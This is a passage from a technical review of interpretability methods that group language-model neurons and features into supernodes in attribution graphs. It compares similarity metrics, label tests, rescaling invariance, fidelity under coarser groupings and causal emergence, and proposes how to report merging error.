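
where $x_i$ is the vector that represents input token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of candidate output $j$. The first is the input list, and the second is the output list, which covers the five most likely outputs.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, let $p$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $q$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The neurons' similarity is the harmonic mean,

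$$s = \frac{2pq}{p + q}$$

or zero if $p$ and $q$ are both zero. The harmonic mean is high only if both values are. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but have opposite effects on the output, $q$ is zero and so is $s$. Arora and colleagues average $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons survive pruning.

Spectral clustering then treats these similarities as the strengths of links between neurons. Let $S$ be the table of similarities and $D$ a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total link strength. The method calculates the normalised Laplacian,

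$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

and uses its $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates. Strongly linked neurons end up close together in these coordinates, and a standard algorithm called k-means divides them into $k$ groups. Without the normalisation by $D$, the method tends to produce one very large group and many tiny ones.

Arora and colleagues evaluate the groups with three metrics:

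- **Size variation** is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. It is 0 for equal groups and about 1.6 for groups of 37, 1, 1 and 1.
- **Silhouette** compares each neuron's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups, 0 for neurons on a border, and negative for neurons that are closer to another group.
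- **Opposing pairs** is the share of pairs within groups whose contributions have opposite signs for every output.

The table gives results for their prompts about state capitals, with 16 groups before the slash and 64 after it.

| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
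| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| K-means on the raw profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

In both rows with an ordinary mean, negative similarities are set to zero. The harmonic mean almost eliminates opposing pairs, which is an improvement because merging such neurons can cancel their effects. But the best method depends on the metric. With 64 groups, the method with the highest silhouette in the table has 5.2% opposing pairs, so choosing by silhouette alone would give a worse grouping.

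A silhouette of 0.19 is also fairly low, and it is computed from the same profiles that formed the groups. Even a higher value would show only that the clustering separated the profiles well, not that the profiles contain the right information. Similar group sizes make a graph easier to read but have no direct connection to fidelity, since a large group of interchangeable neurons can be a good merge.

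### What similar gradients leave untested

The opposing-pairs metric counts two neurons as opposing only if they push every output in opposite directions. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the logit for "Austin" and 4 to the logit for "Houston", and another adds 4 and 5 respectively. All four contributions are positive, so the metric doesn't count the pair, and the cosine similarity of the output lists is 0.98. But the first neuron raises Austin's lead over Houston by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. If these are the only plausible answers, their probabilities depend only on that lead. Subtracting each neuron's average contribution before comparing would reveal the conflict, because the lists become $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$, with a similarity of −1.

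The profiles also leave out the route from a neuron to the output. One neuron might raise "Austin" by activating the Texas group, and another might raise it by the same amount through a group that promotes capitals. Their output lists would be identical, but if a researcher holds the Texas group fixed, only the first neuron loses its effect. Similar effects on the final answer therefore don't satisfy the invariance condition, which requires members to be interchangeable for every group that receives input from them.

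The gradients also describe a simplified network. Arora and colleagues treat nonlinear functions as constant multipliers and block gradients through the computation of attention weights. The profiles therefore miss effects on those weights, and they can't show how ablating one neuron changes another's effect, as ablating $a$ changes the effect of $b$ in $y = ab$.

Despite these gaps, attribution profiles are probably a better starting point than a list of topics, because they include each neuron's effect on the output.

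### Labels describe what members share

A label can fit a group well even if the group's members differ in ways that matter for predictions. Arora and colleagues score a description by how well a language model can use it to predict the group's profile. For eight hand-made supernodes on the Dallas prompt, machine-written descriptions scored about the same as an expert's on the input profile (mean correlation 0.77 versus 0.78) and higher on the output profile (0.81 versus 0.65). This advantage may come partly from keeping the best of 20 machine-written descriptions for each supernode.

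This score can't detect disagreement within a group because the profile is an average over its members. Two members that contribute 3 and −1 to the logit for "Austin" have the same average as two that contribute 1 each. A given description would get the same score for both groups, although only the members of the second are interchangeable.

Patel and colleagues instead test labels with two tasks. In feature detection, a language model gets a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. In text detection, it gets ten texts and has to pick the five that activate the group's features. The wrong options in both tasks come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

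| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | n/a | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | n/a | 10% | 50% |

Random groups score close to chance, so these tests detect groups with nothing in common. The automatic groups match the human ones on text detection and do much better on feature detection. Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other language models as judges, so the result probably doesn't depend on one judge's preferences.

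However, the feature detection result probably exaggerates the advantage of automatic grouping. The method groups features by their descriptions, and the test also depends on whether descriptions match. The wrong options also differ between groupings. A human annotator who pins four Texas features may leave several others ungrouped, and one of those could appear as a wrong option that fits the label. The full automatic method groups most of the relevant features, so its wrong options are easier to rule out.

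This may also explain why feature detection improves as the groups grow from 4 to 26 members. In the extreme case, a researcher could merge all the relevant features into one group labelled "Texas, its cities and state capitals". If the ungrouped features mostly concern grammar and punctuation, a language model should find the test easy, but the merged graph would have no steps left to explain.

### High scores on arithmetic

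Addition prompts give a clearer example of uninformative groups that score well. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts with Gemma-2-2B to see whether the groups would reveal similar paths.

A language model sorted the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. About 65% of the names referred to tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% to producing a number. Only 12 names, or less than 1%, described an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on 20 of the graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The text score is lower than on the earlier prompts but well above the 50% expected from guessing.

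Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. It is less clear whether the merging or the naming is at fault. If a group called "digits" contains only features with the same role, a better name would be enough. But if it contains one feature for numbers that end in 6 and another for numbers near 60, suppressing each would affect a different digit of the answer, and no name would let a reader predict both effects from the group.

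The descriptions may also omit relevant information because they rely mainly on short example texts. Arora and colleagues found that, after the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens become less and less sufficient to explain why a neuron is active. Two features can therefore look alike in short excerpts but depend on different earlier parts of the prompt.

Results from untrained networks are another reason to be cautious about these scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, including versions with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on random and trained models. One plausible reason is that a random network still passes on information about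 its input tokens, so a feature can respond to a recognisable word without being part of any learned computation.

These results are about single features, so they don't show that supernodes from random networks would score equally well. But a group's description has the same weakness if it is built from its members' descriptions. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks, and the same control would be useful for grouping. If groups from a randomised network also get 80% on feature detection, a similar score on the trained network is little evidence of how that network computes its answers.

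### Rescaling a network without changing it

Another way to check a score is to rewrite the network without changing the function it computes, then see whether the score changes. One such rewrite rescales a ReLU unit by multiplying its activation by a positive number $s$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $s$. The two networks also respond identically when a researcher zeroes the unit's activation, doubles it or replaces it with the unit's activation from another input.

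The two networks behave identically, so a score that selects different units in them depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Asiaee compares two scores for deciding which units to keep. If $w$ is the vector of a unit's outgoing weights, the scores change under rescaling as follows:

$$\text{Var}(sa) = s^2\, \text{Var}(a), \qquad \text{Var}(sa)\, \Big\lVert \frac{w}{s} \Big\rVert^2 = \text{Var}(a)\, \lVert w \rVert^2$$

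The variance score depends on $s$, while the logit-based score doesn't. Suppose one unit has a variance of 4 and outgoing weights of length 0.5, and another has a variance of 1 and outgoing weights of length 2. Their logit-based scores are 1 and 4, so selecting by that score keeps the second unit, while selecting by variance keeps the first. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it lowers the unit's variance to 0.04, so selecting by variance now keeps the second unit.

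In Asiaee's rescaling test on a small image classifier, each method chose 128 of 256 units before and after the random rescaling. The overlap is the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. Two random selections of 128 units have 64 units in common on average and 192 in either, which gives an overlap of about 0.333.

| Selection method | Overlap, factors 0.01 to 100 | Overlap, factors 0.1 to 10 |
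|---|---|---|
| Effect on logits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation variance | 0.346 | 0.371 |
| Magnitude | 0.359 | 0.378 |

An overlap of 0.346 corresponds to about 66 shared units, only two more than expected by chance. A larger image classifier gave similar results.

The unstable selection also reduced fidelity. After the strongest rescaling, the network reduced by variance had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) 0.131 lower than the network reduced by effect on logits. Without rescaling, the difference was about 0.009, which could easily be due to chance. Variance can therefore work well, but its success depends on the trained network's units happening to have convenient scales.

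The same test applies to the scores for grouped graphs. Replacement and completeness pass it because they use shares of influence in which the factors cancel. They still can't detect a bad merge, so passing the test is necessary but far from sufficient.

ADAG's similarity also stays the same under positive rescaling, since cosine similarity ignores the length of a list and the factors cancel in a neuron's contributions. But Llama's MLP neurons multiply two signals together, so flipping the sign of one signal and of the neuron's outgoing weights also leaves the network unchanged. By the published formulas, this flips the sign of every entry in the neuron's input list and leaves its output list unchanged. If one of two neurons with identical profiles were flipped this way, their similarity would drop from 1 to 0, even though both still do the same job. Dividing the input list by the neuron's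 activation would remove this dependence on sign.

Group summaries can also fail the test. If two members each have an activation of 1, their sum is 2. Rescaling one member by a factor of 100 raises the sum to 101 without changing what the network does. Summing the members' contributions to a particular logit avoids this problem because each contribution already includes the outgoing weights.

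## How coarse can the grouping get before fidelity collapses?

No published study appears to vary the number of groups in a language-model circuit and measure the merging error at each step. The closest experiments instead drop units, test whole nodes rather than single connections, sum scores across token positions, or prune at several levels at once. They still give some idea of what a coarse description loses, as long as one keeps track of what each experiment made coarser.

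### Two groups can lose nothing or everything

The number of groups doesn't determine the error by itself. Suppose four components have independent activations $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with equal variance, and one reader computes $y = a + b - c - d$. A researcher merges the components one step at a time and summarizes each group by the sum of its members' activations. The table shows the share of the variance of $y$ that the best linear prediction from these sums fails to explain.

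| Number of groups | Best grouping | Worst grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The best sequence merges $a$ with $b$ and then $c$ with $d$. It loses no variance until the last merge, which loses all of it. The worst sequence starts by merging $a$ with $c$, which have opposite effects, and this loses half of the variance. Fidelity in the same circuit can therefore drop suddenly or decline steadily, depending on the order of the merges.

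*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) comes closest to such a sweep. Its method starts from an attribution graph and uses spectral clustering to merge nodes into supernodes, then repeatedly merges those into larger ones. A graph neural network picks promising supernodes at each level, and the search then works back down to single features.

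Uddin and colleagues' preservation score, which reaches 91% on modular arithmetic, is the accuracy of the extracted circuit divided by the accuracy of the full model. They compute it for the final circuit of single features, not for the merged levels, so it doesn't measure the merging error. They already build the graphs needed to measure that error, but they would also need a prediction from each level for the same set of interventions.

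### Dropping units instead of merging them

Asiaee measured how fidelity changes as an image classifier's last hidden layer shrinks. The main method keeps the units that matter most for the logits and replaces each of the others with a constant, its mean activation, so it drops units rather than merging them. Asiaee computed the IIA from 2,000 swaps between images, in which each kept unit had a 50% chance of taking its value from the other image.

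| Network | Method | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | Best units by logit effect | 0.858 | 0.675 | 0.483 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | Random units | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.378 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | Linear replacement | 0.388 | 0.282 | 0.217 |
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 | Best units by logit effect | 0.628 | 0.369 | 0.159 |

With every unit kept, the IIA is 1 by definition. The small network's IIA then falls by 0.14, 0.18 and 0.19 as the share of units kept drops to 75%, 50% and 25%, which is a nearly linear decline. ResNet-56's IIA falls most at the start, by 0.37 when the share drops to 75%.

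The two networks are hard to compare by the share of units kept. The small network has 256 units in this layer and sorts images into ten classes, while ResNet-56 has 64 units for 100 classes. Keeping 25% leaves 64 units for ten classes in the small network and 16 units for 100 classes in ResNet-56, so it isn't surprising that ResNet-56 does worse. Even if a quarter of the components is enough in one network, it may not be enough in another.

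Choosing units well improves IIA modestly at every size. On the small network, selecting by logit effect gives an IIA 0.10 to 0.14 higher than random selection. Keeping half of the units, chosen by logit effect, still gives a lower IIA than keeping three quarters of them at random.

### Why linear replacement did worse than random selection

Linear replacement, the method most like merging, replaces each dropped unit with a linear function of some of the kept units. This is more flexible than using a constant, which is a linear function with all its weights set to zero. But without retraining, linear replacement had a far lower IIA than random selection at every size.

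Asiaee suggests that the extra flexibility either overfits the data used for the fit or improves a measure that doesn't carry over to swaps. A small example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose a kept unit $a$ and a dropped unit $b$ are in the same layer, and the output is $a + b$. Both units are 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. The linear replacement for $b$ is then $a$, and the constant replacement is 2.

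| Run | Original output | Linear replacement | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input, both 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Same input, $a$ swapped to 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Same input, both swapped to 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The linear replacement makes no error on ordinary inputs, but it makes the larger error when $a$ changes alone. Units in the same layer don't affect each other, so $b$ stays at 1 in the real network. The linear replacement still raises its estimate of $b$, because it learned a correlation that the swap breaks.

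Other results fit this account. In a separate test, the small network still classified 86% to 87% of ordinary images correctly after half of its units were replaced with linear functions of the kept units, depending on how much data was used to fit the functions. Its IIA at that size was only 0.28. IIA was about 0.265 whether the kept units were chosen at random or by either of two correlation-based methods.

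But this can't be the whole explanation, because linear replacement also failed on ordinary images in a small vision transformer. Its accuracy before retraining was 3% to 4%, compared with about 84% for random selection. Overfitting seems more likely there, since the fit used only 1,024 images.

Linear replacement doesn't always lower the IIA. On a network for recognising handwritten digits, with 64 of 512 units kept, it raised the IIA by about 0.05 and the KL divergence from the original network by about 1.2, compared with constant replacement. The top answer was therefore right more often, but the probabilities were much further from the original network's.

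These results are weaker evidence against merging than they seem, because the swaps in the experiment changed kept units without changing the dropped units that depend on the same inputs. They show that a merged unit poorly predicts what happens when one member changes alone, but they don't show how well it predicts what happens when the whole group changes. A joint intervention on a supernode is like the last row of the example, where the linear replacement is exact.

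### Whole nodes or single edges

A test can be coarse even if the circuit isn't. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the same circuits in two ways and got very different scores. Their main task is copying. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C" again, the model should produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

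The components of these circuits are attention heads and MLP blocks. To extract a circuit, an algorithm starts with all the connections between them and removes each one that has little effect on the output. There are then two ways to test what is left:

- An **edge-level** test keeps only the chosen edges intact. All other edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replace the repeated part.
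- A **source-level** test keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one chosen edge.

Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, these shared edges alone gave about 12% accuracy. Restoring all the other outgoing edges of the same nodes raised it to about 97%, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

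The deliberately incomplete set of edges scored 97%, while the complete circuits averaged 88% in the edge-level test. The incomplete set scored higher only because the test that gave it 97% put back connections that nobody had chosen. The 85-point gap is also an extreme case. For the complete circuits in that model, the gap can't be more than about 12 points, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

A coarse test can hide an error. Suppose a head sends information to two later heads and the task needs both edges, but the circuit includes only one. The circuit fails the edge-level test but passes the source-level test, because the source-level test restores the missing edge along with all the head's other outgoing edges.

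A source-level test can also hide redundancy. Suppose either of two connections from the same source is enough, and two extractions keep different ones. The source-level test treats the resulting circuits as identical, but an edge-level test shows that they differ and both work, which suggests that neither edge is necessary.

This second situation was common in the copying circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same band, yet each circuit did about as well on another extraction's test data as on its own. Edges found in only one band improved performance on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as they did on that band. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared edges and the full circuit.

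Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The main limits are that they compared source-level and edge-level tests only on the copying task, and that all the models belong to one family.

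Interventions on supernodes are designed to test the effect of the source supernode rather than of individual edges. When a researcher suppresses the Texas supernode, the change travels along every outgoing edge of its members, including edges that the grouped graph leaves out. A correct final answer therefore doesn't confirm any particular merged edge. To test the edge from Texas to "Say (Austin)", the researcher would have to pass the change along only that edge and keep the other inputs to later components at their original values.

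### Adding up across token positions

Most automatic circuit methods also merge across token positions. They give each connection one score for the whole prompt, although it may do different things at different tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this can cause.

Summing an edge's scores across positions can misrank it in two ways. The first is cancellation, where positive and negative scores offset each other. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another has a total of 5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions. The second is overestimation, where an edge with small effects at many positions outranks an edge with a large effect at one position. For example, an edge that scores 12 at each of ten positions has a total of 120 and outranks an edge that scores 100 at only one.

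To find out how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They compared a ranking whose scores can cancel across positions with one whose scores can't. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% between rankings made with the same method on different parts of the data. Overestimation had a similar effect, 17.5% compared with 3.6%. The differences fell to about 12% among the top 10% of edges, so the most important edges were the most affected.

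In one task, the model has to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits with separate edges for each position were as faithful on this task as the usual circuits, which ignore position, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction follows from how the circuits are defined, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each chosen edge at every position. Still, the result shows that merging an edge across positions can add a lot of irrelevant computation to a circuit.

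Keeping every position separate only works if all prompts have the same length and structure. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues merge tokens into spans with the same role. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both become the subject. A span's edge score is the sum of the scores within it. In experiments with two language models and three tasks, circuits built from spans balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits that ignored position.

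This is one of the few cases where researchers compared a meaningful grouping with a coarser one, and the meaningful one did better. But scores within a span can still cancel, so the method only reduces the problem.

Supernodes need the same care, since methods that group features by description ignore token position and can merge features whose effects cancel.

### Inside a component

Even attention heads and MLP blocks are groups, since each contains many smaller parts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, prune at five levels in a single training run: whole blocks, attention heads, MLPs, and the neurons in each of the last two. Every unit gets a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

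$$h = m\, h_{\text{clean}} + (1 - m)\, h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where the two activations come from the original prompt and a slightly changed one. Training penalises masks that stay open, so a unit keeps its clean activation only if the task needs it. Switching off a component also switches off everything inside it.

Haider and colleagues found that many neurons inside "important" components weren't needed for the task. How much they could remove also depended on the task. All MLP blocks were essential for choosing between two names, but most could be removed when the task was to complete a year.

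Pruning doesn't measure merging error, but it points to a risk for group summaries. If only two of a group's ten members matter, a plain sum will also change when the other eight do, so the grouped graph will predict an effect that doesn't occur. Weighting each member in the sum by its effect on the components that read from the group avoids this.

A group's members can also be active together without contributing anything as a group. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposes groups of heads based on shared activity and then ablates them. It describes one way for a group to fail, in which all its heads add a similar signal and the rest of the network compensates for that signal before the output.

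Sometimes no grouping of neurons works well, however fine or coarse, because the network doesn't divide its work between neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for two parts that each support a different task. In a successful split, removing either part harms only the task it supports. Their index is higher for cleaner splits.

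| How the network is split | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are the functions the neurons apply to their inputs. In the tanh network, even a search for a better assignment of neurons to tasks reached only 0.08. The two computations were partly separable, but along directions that mix many neurons.

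Saha and colleagues changed the coordinates but kept the number of groups the same. Their result means that if 20 groups of neurons give poor fidelity, 40 won't necessarily fix it, since the boundaries may be in the wrong place however many groups there are. Flexible maps can find separations that the network doesn't use, but Saha and colleagues tested theirs with an ablation on new data, which is harder to pass by accident than a correlation test.

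### Can a coarser graph be the better causal account?

The theory of causal emergence holds that a coarser description can be better than a detailed one, not just simpler and less accurate. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The exact positions of all the air particles in a room would predict the thermostat's reading, but they aren't necessary for it, because many other arrangements give the same reading. The temperature is necessary, so it better explains what caused the reading.

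To measure this, one sets a system to each of its $n$ states equally often and records the next state. Let $H(E)$ be the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of the next state overall, and $H(E \mid c)$ the entropy once we know the starting state $c$. The effectiveness is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{H(E) - \text{mean } H(E \mid c)}{\log_2 n}$$

The numerator is called the effective information. The score is high if each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects.

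Take a system with four states in which states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself.

| Description | Effective information | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 bits | 0.41 |
| Merge 1, 2 and 3 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Merge 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 0.31 bits | 0.31 |

Merging the three states that have the same effect raises the score, and merging states 3 and 4, which have different effects, lowers it. The score therefore rises when a merge satisfies the invariance condition and can fall when it doesn't. Hoel notes that many coarse descriptions score the same as the detailed one or lower.

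However, the increase from 0.81 bits to 1 bit comes from a change in the interventions. Before the merge, three of the four interventions set the system to state 1, 2 or 3. After the merge, only one of the two interventions sets it to the merged state. If the interventions still set the system to the merged state three quarters of the time, the effective information would stay at 0.81 bits. Merging can't increase the information about the outcome when the interventions are held fixed. The rest of the gain in effectiveness comes from dividing by a smaller $\log_2 n$.

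Hoel acknowledges that critics have objected to the equal weighting in the original version of the theory. The new version uses two more basic quantities, how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect, but its calculations still weight all states at a given level equally. The defence is that a causal analysis should cover all the states a system could be in, not only the common ones. This is reasonable for a question about causes, but merging error concerns predictions for specific prompts and interventions, and for those the weighting has to stay the same when the grain changes.

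A high score also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes building the merged model by averaging the transitions of the merged states, and notes that the result matches a model fitted directly to the coarse states only under a closure condition. The grouping in the last row of the table doesn't meet that condition. If the system starts in the group $\{3, 4\}$, with either state equally likely, it has a 0.5 probability of being in that group after two steps, but the averaged model predicts 0.25. Hoel discards descriptions that are inconsistent in this way.

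Makou and colleagues compare their source-level results to causal emergence because circuits look more faithful under this coarser test. The comparison seems too generous. The source-level score rises because the test restores edges, not because a coarse variable explains the output better.

Makou and colleagues' other results are a better example. The list of edges changes from one extraction to the next, but 85% to 100% of the standard copying mechanism appears in every condition. In this mechanism, some heads track the previous token and others use this to find and copy the next one. The two-step mechanism seems necessary even though few individual edges do, so describing the circuit at that level may give the better causal account. However, they didn't compute effectiveness or a similar score.

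*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) sets a stricter minimum for any claim of emergence, requiring the coarse variables to give a shorter description that still predicts the system's behaviour. A supernode graph with an unknown merging error may meet this standard, but has not yet been shown to. Asiaee's experiments don't settle the question, because dropping units is a different operation from merging units with the same effect.

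### A threshold or a gradual decline?

None of these experiments shows a general threshold, and Asiaee's tested only three sizes per network, too few to locate one precisely. They show a decline in fidelity whose shape depends on the measure. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the IIA falls by similar amounts with each quarter of the units, but the KL divergence rises by increasing amounts, from 0.08 to 0.43 to 1.03.

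Ordinary accuracy can stay almost constant while fidelity falls. On the network for handwritten digits, going from 75% to 50% of the units lowered accuracy only from 98.1% to 98.0%, while the IIA fell from 0.952 to 0.782. Judged by accuracy alone, half of the units would seem superfluous. In the vision transformer, removing up to three quarters of the MLP neurons in the last block hardly affected accuracy, even when the neurons were chosen at random. This probably reflects how little the task needs that block more than how coarse a circuit can be.

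Fidelity also depends on the task. A small network trained on a logical rule with four relevant inputs still had an IIA of 0.814 with a quarter of its units, compared with 0.483 and 0.159 for the image classifiers. Part of the difference is because the small network only answers yes or no, so two unrelated models would agree about half the time.

A pass mark can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. If a study counts a circuit as adequate above 80% accuracy, a circuit that slips from 82% to 79% goes from passing to failing. *ApproxBrain*, which reduces simulated nervous systems, therefore reports whether the reduced circuit still performs its task separately from how closely it matches the original. One published circuit reportedly keeps its rhythm but no longer adjusts the frequency to the stimulus, so it could still perform its task while matching the original much less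 closely.

Real, sudden drops in fidelity are still possible, and redundancy is one reason to expect them. In the largest copying model, the edges shared by all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but the edges shared by at least three conditions kept nearly all of it. When several routes can do the same job, removing most of them may have little effect until the last one is removed. This drop comes from pruning, however, and merging two equivalent routes into one node might not reduce fidelity.

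Merging seems most likely to make fidelity collapse when it joins two steps that a researcher wants to change separately. In the Dallas prompt, a graph that merges the state, "Texas", with the answer, "Austin", can still predict the right output, but not what happens when someone replaces Texas with California and lets the rest of the network respond. The smallest safe number of groups therefore depends on which interventions the graph has to predict. For arithmetic, even a fairly fine grouping may be too coarse, since Patel and colleagues' groups rarely matched a step of the calculation.

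## How should a report state what the grouped graph fails to predict?

A useful report puts the grouped graph's prediction error next to the ungrouped graph's, for the same interventions on the same prompts, and says which interventions account for the difference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a general protocol for claims about a network's internals: define the scope, choose baselines, vary the random seeds and settings, score the method on several dimensions, and report every score along with the failures. The same outline works for merging, with the ungrouped graph as an extra baseline:

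1. Write down the prompts, the interventions and the output measure before running any test.
2. Predict the effect of every intervention twice, once from the ungrouped graph and once from the grouped one.
3. Carry out the interventions in the original network and measure their effects.
4. Report both errors and the difference between them, with a confidence interval.
5. Show how the errors vary between prompts and between kinds of intervention, including the worst cases.
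6. Repeat the calculation for finer, coarser and random groupings.

Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds for such scores may have no theoretical basis. It therefore seems better to report the errors themselves than to call a grouping "faithful".

### The unpredicted share

Suppose the output measure is the lead of "Austin", meaning its logit minus the logit of the next most likely answer. For intervention $k$, let $y_k$ be the measured change in the lead and $\hat{y}_k$ the change that a graph predicts. If $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the measured changes, the unpredicted share is

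$$U = \frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}$$

$U$ is 0 if every prediction is exact. It is 1 if the graph does no better than someone who predicts the average effect every time, and it can be higher than 1. (Statisticians will recognise it as $1 - R^2$.)

Here is an example with five interventions, each of which lowers the lead:

| Measured drop | Ungrouped prediction | Squared error | Grouped prediction | Squared error |
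|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The mean drop is 4, and the squared deviations from it add up to 20. The squared errors add up to 4 for the ungrouped graph and 7 for the grouped one, so the graphs leave 20% and 35% of the variance unpredicted. Merging adds 15 percentage points, which is the merging error with squared error as the distance, divided by the variance of the measured effects.

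Merging made the second and fifth predictions worse and the fourth one better, which the total doesn't show. The fifth intervention, which has the largest effect, adds 3 to the sum of squared errors, equal to the entire net increase.

$U$ also depends on how much the effects vary across interventions. If all five interventions had lowered the lead by about 4, the same errors would have given a share far above 100%. Adding a few very strong interventions that both graphs predict roughly right would lower the share. A report should therefore also give the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in logits, which is 0.9 for the ungrouped graph and 1.2 for the grouped one.

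### When another measure fits better

**Rank correlation** is suitable when the predictions and measured effects are in different units, or when the graph is used only to identify the most influential groups. Otherwise, it is a poor measure of merging error. In the example above, the rank correlation is 0.90 for the ungrouped graph and 0.89 for the grouped one, although merging nearly doubled the squared error. The grouped graph gets the order almost right but underestimates the largest effect.

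KL divergence is the better choice when an intervention spreads probability over many answers. Suppressing the Texas supernode might move probability from "Austin" to dozens of other cities, and a single lead can't describe that. The graph then has to predict a logit for every plausible answer. KL divergence has no upper limit, so readers need a reference value, such as the divergence when the prediction is that the intervention changes nothing.

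Counting changed answers makes sense if people will use the graph to predict the model's answers. Like interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the count needs to be compared with a baseline that always predicts "no change".

It is fine to report several of these, as long as the researcher chose the main one before seeing the results.

### Choices to fix in advance

A circuit's faithfulness score is usually a comparison between the full network's output and its output after some ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score depends heavily on details of the ablation that look unimportant. They list six choices:

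| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| Component | A whole node, a single edge, a full path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, the mean, noise, the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, specific positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, restore a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, everything outside the circuit |

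In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. The output metric is a seventh choice. A test of transcoder supernodes adds at least two more, because the researcher must choose a range of layers and whether the network recomputes its attention patterns.

The best-known case is the GPT-2 small circuit that chooses between two names. Its discoverers described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes. An online summary, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that under a more precise test, this circuit and another published one are much less faithful than the original studies reported.

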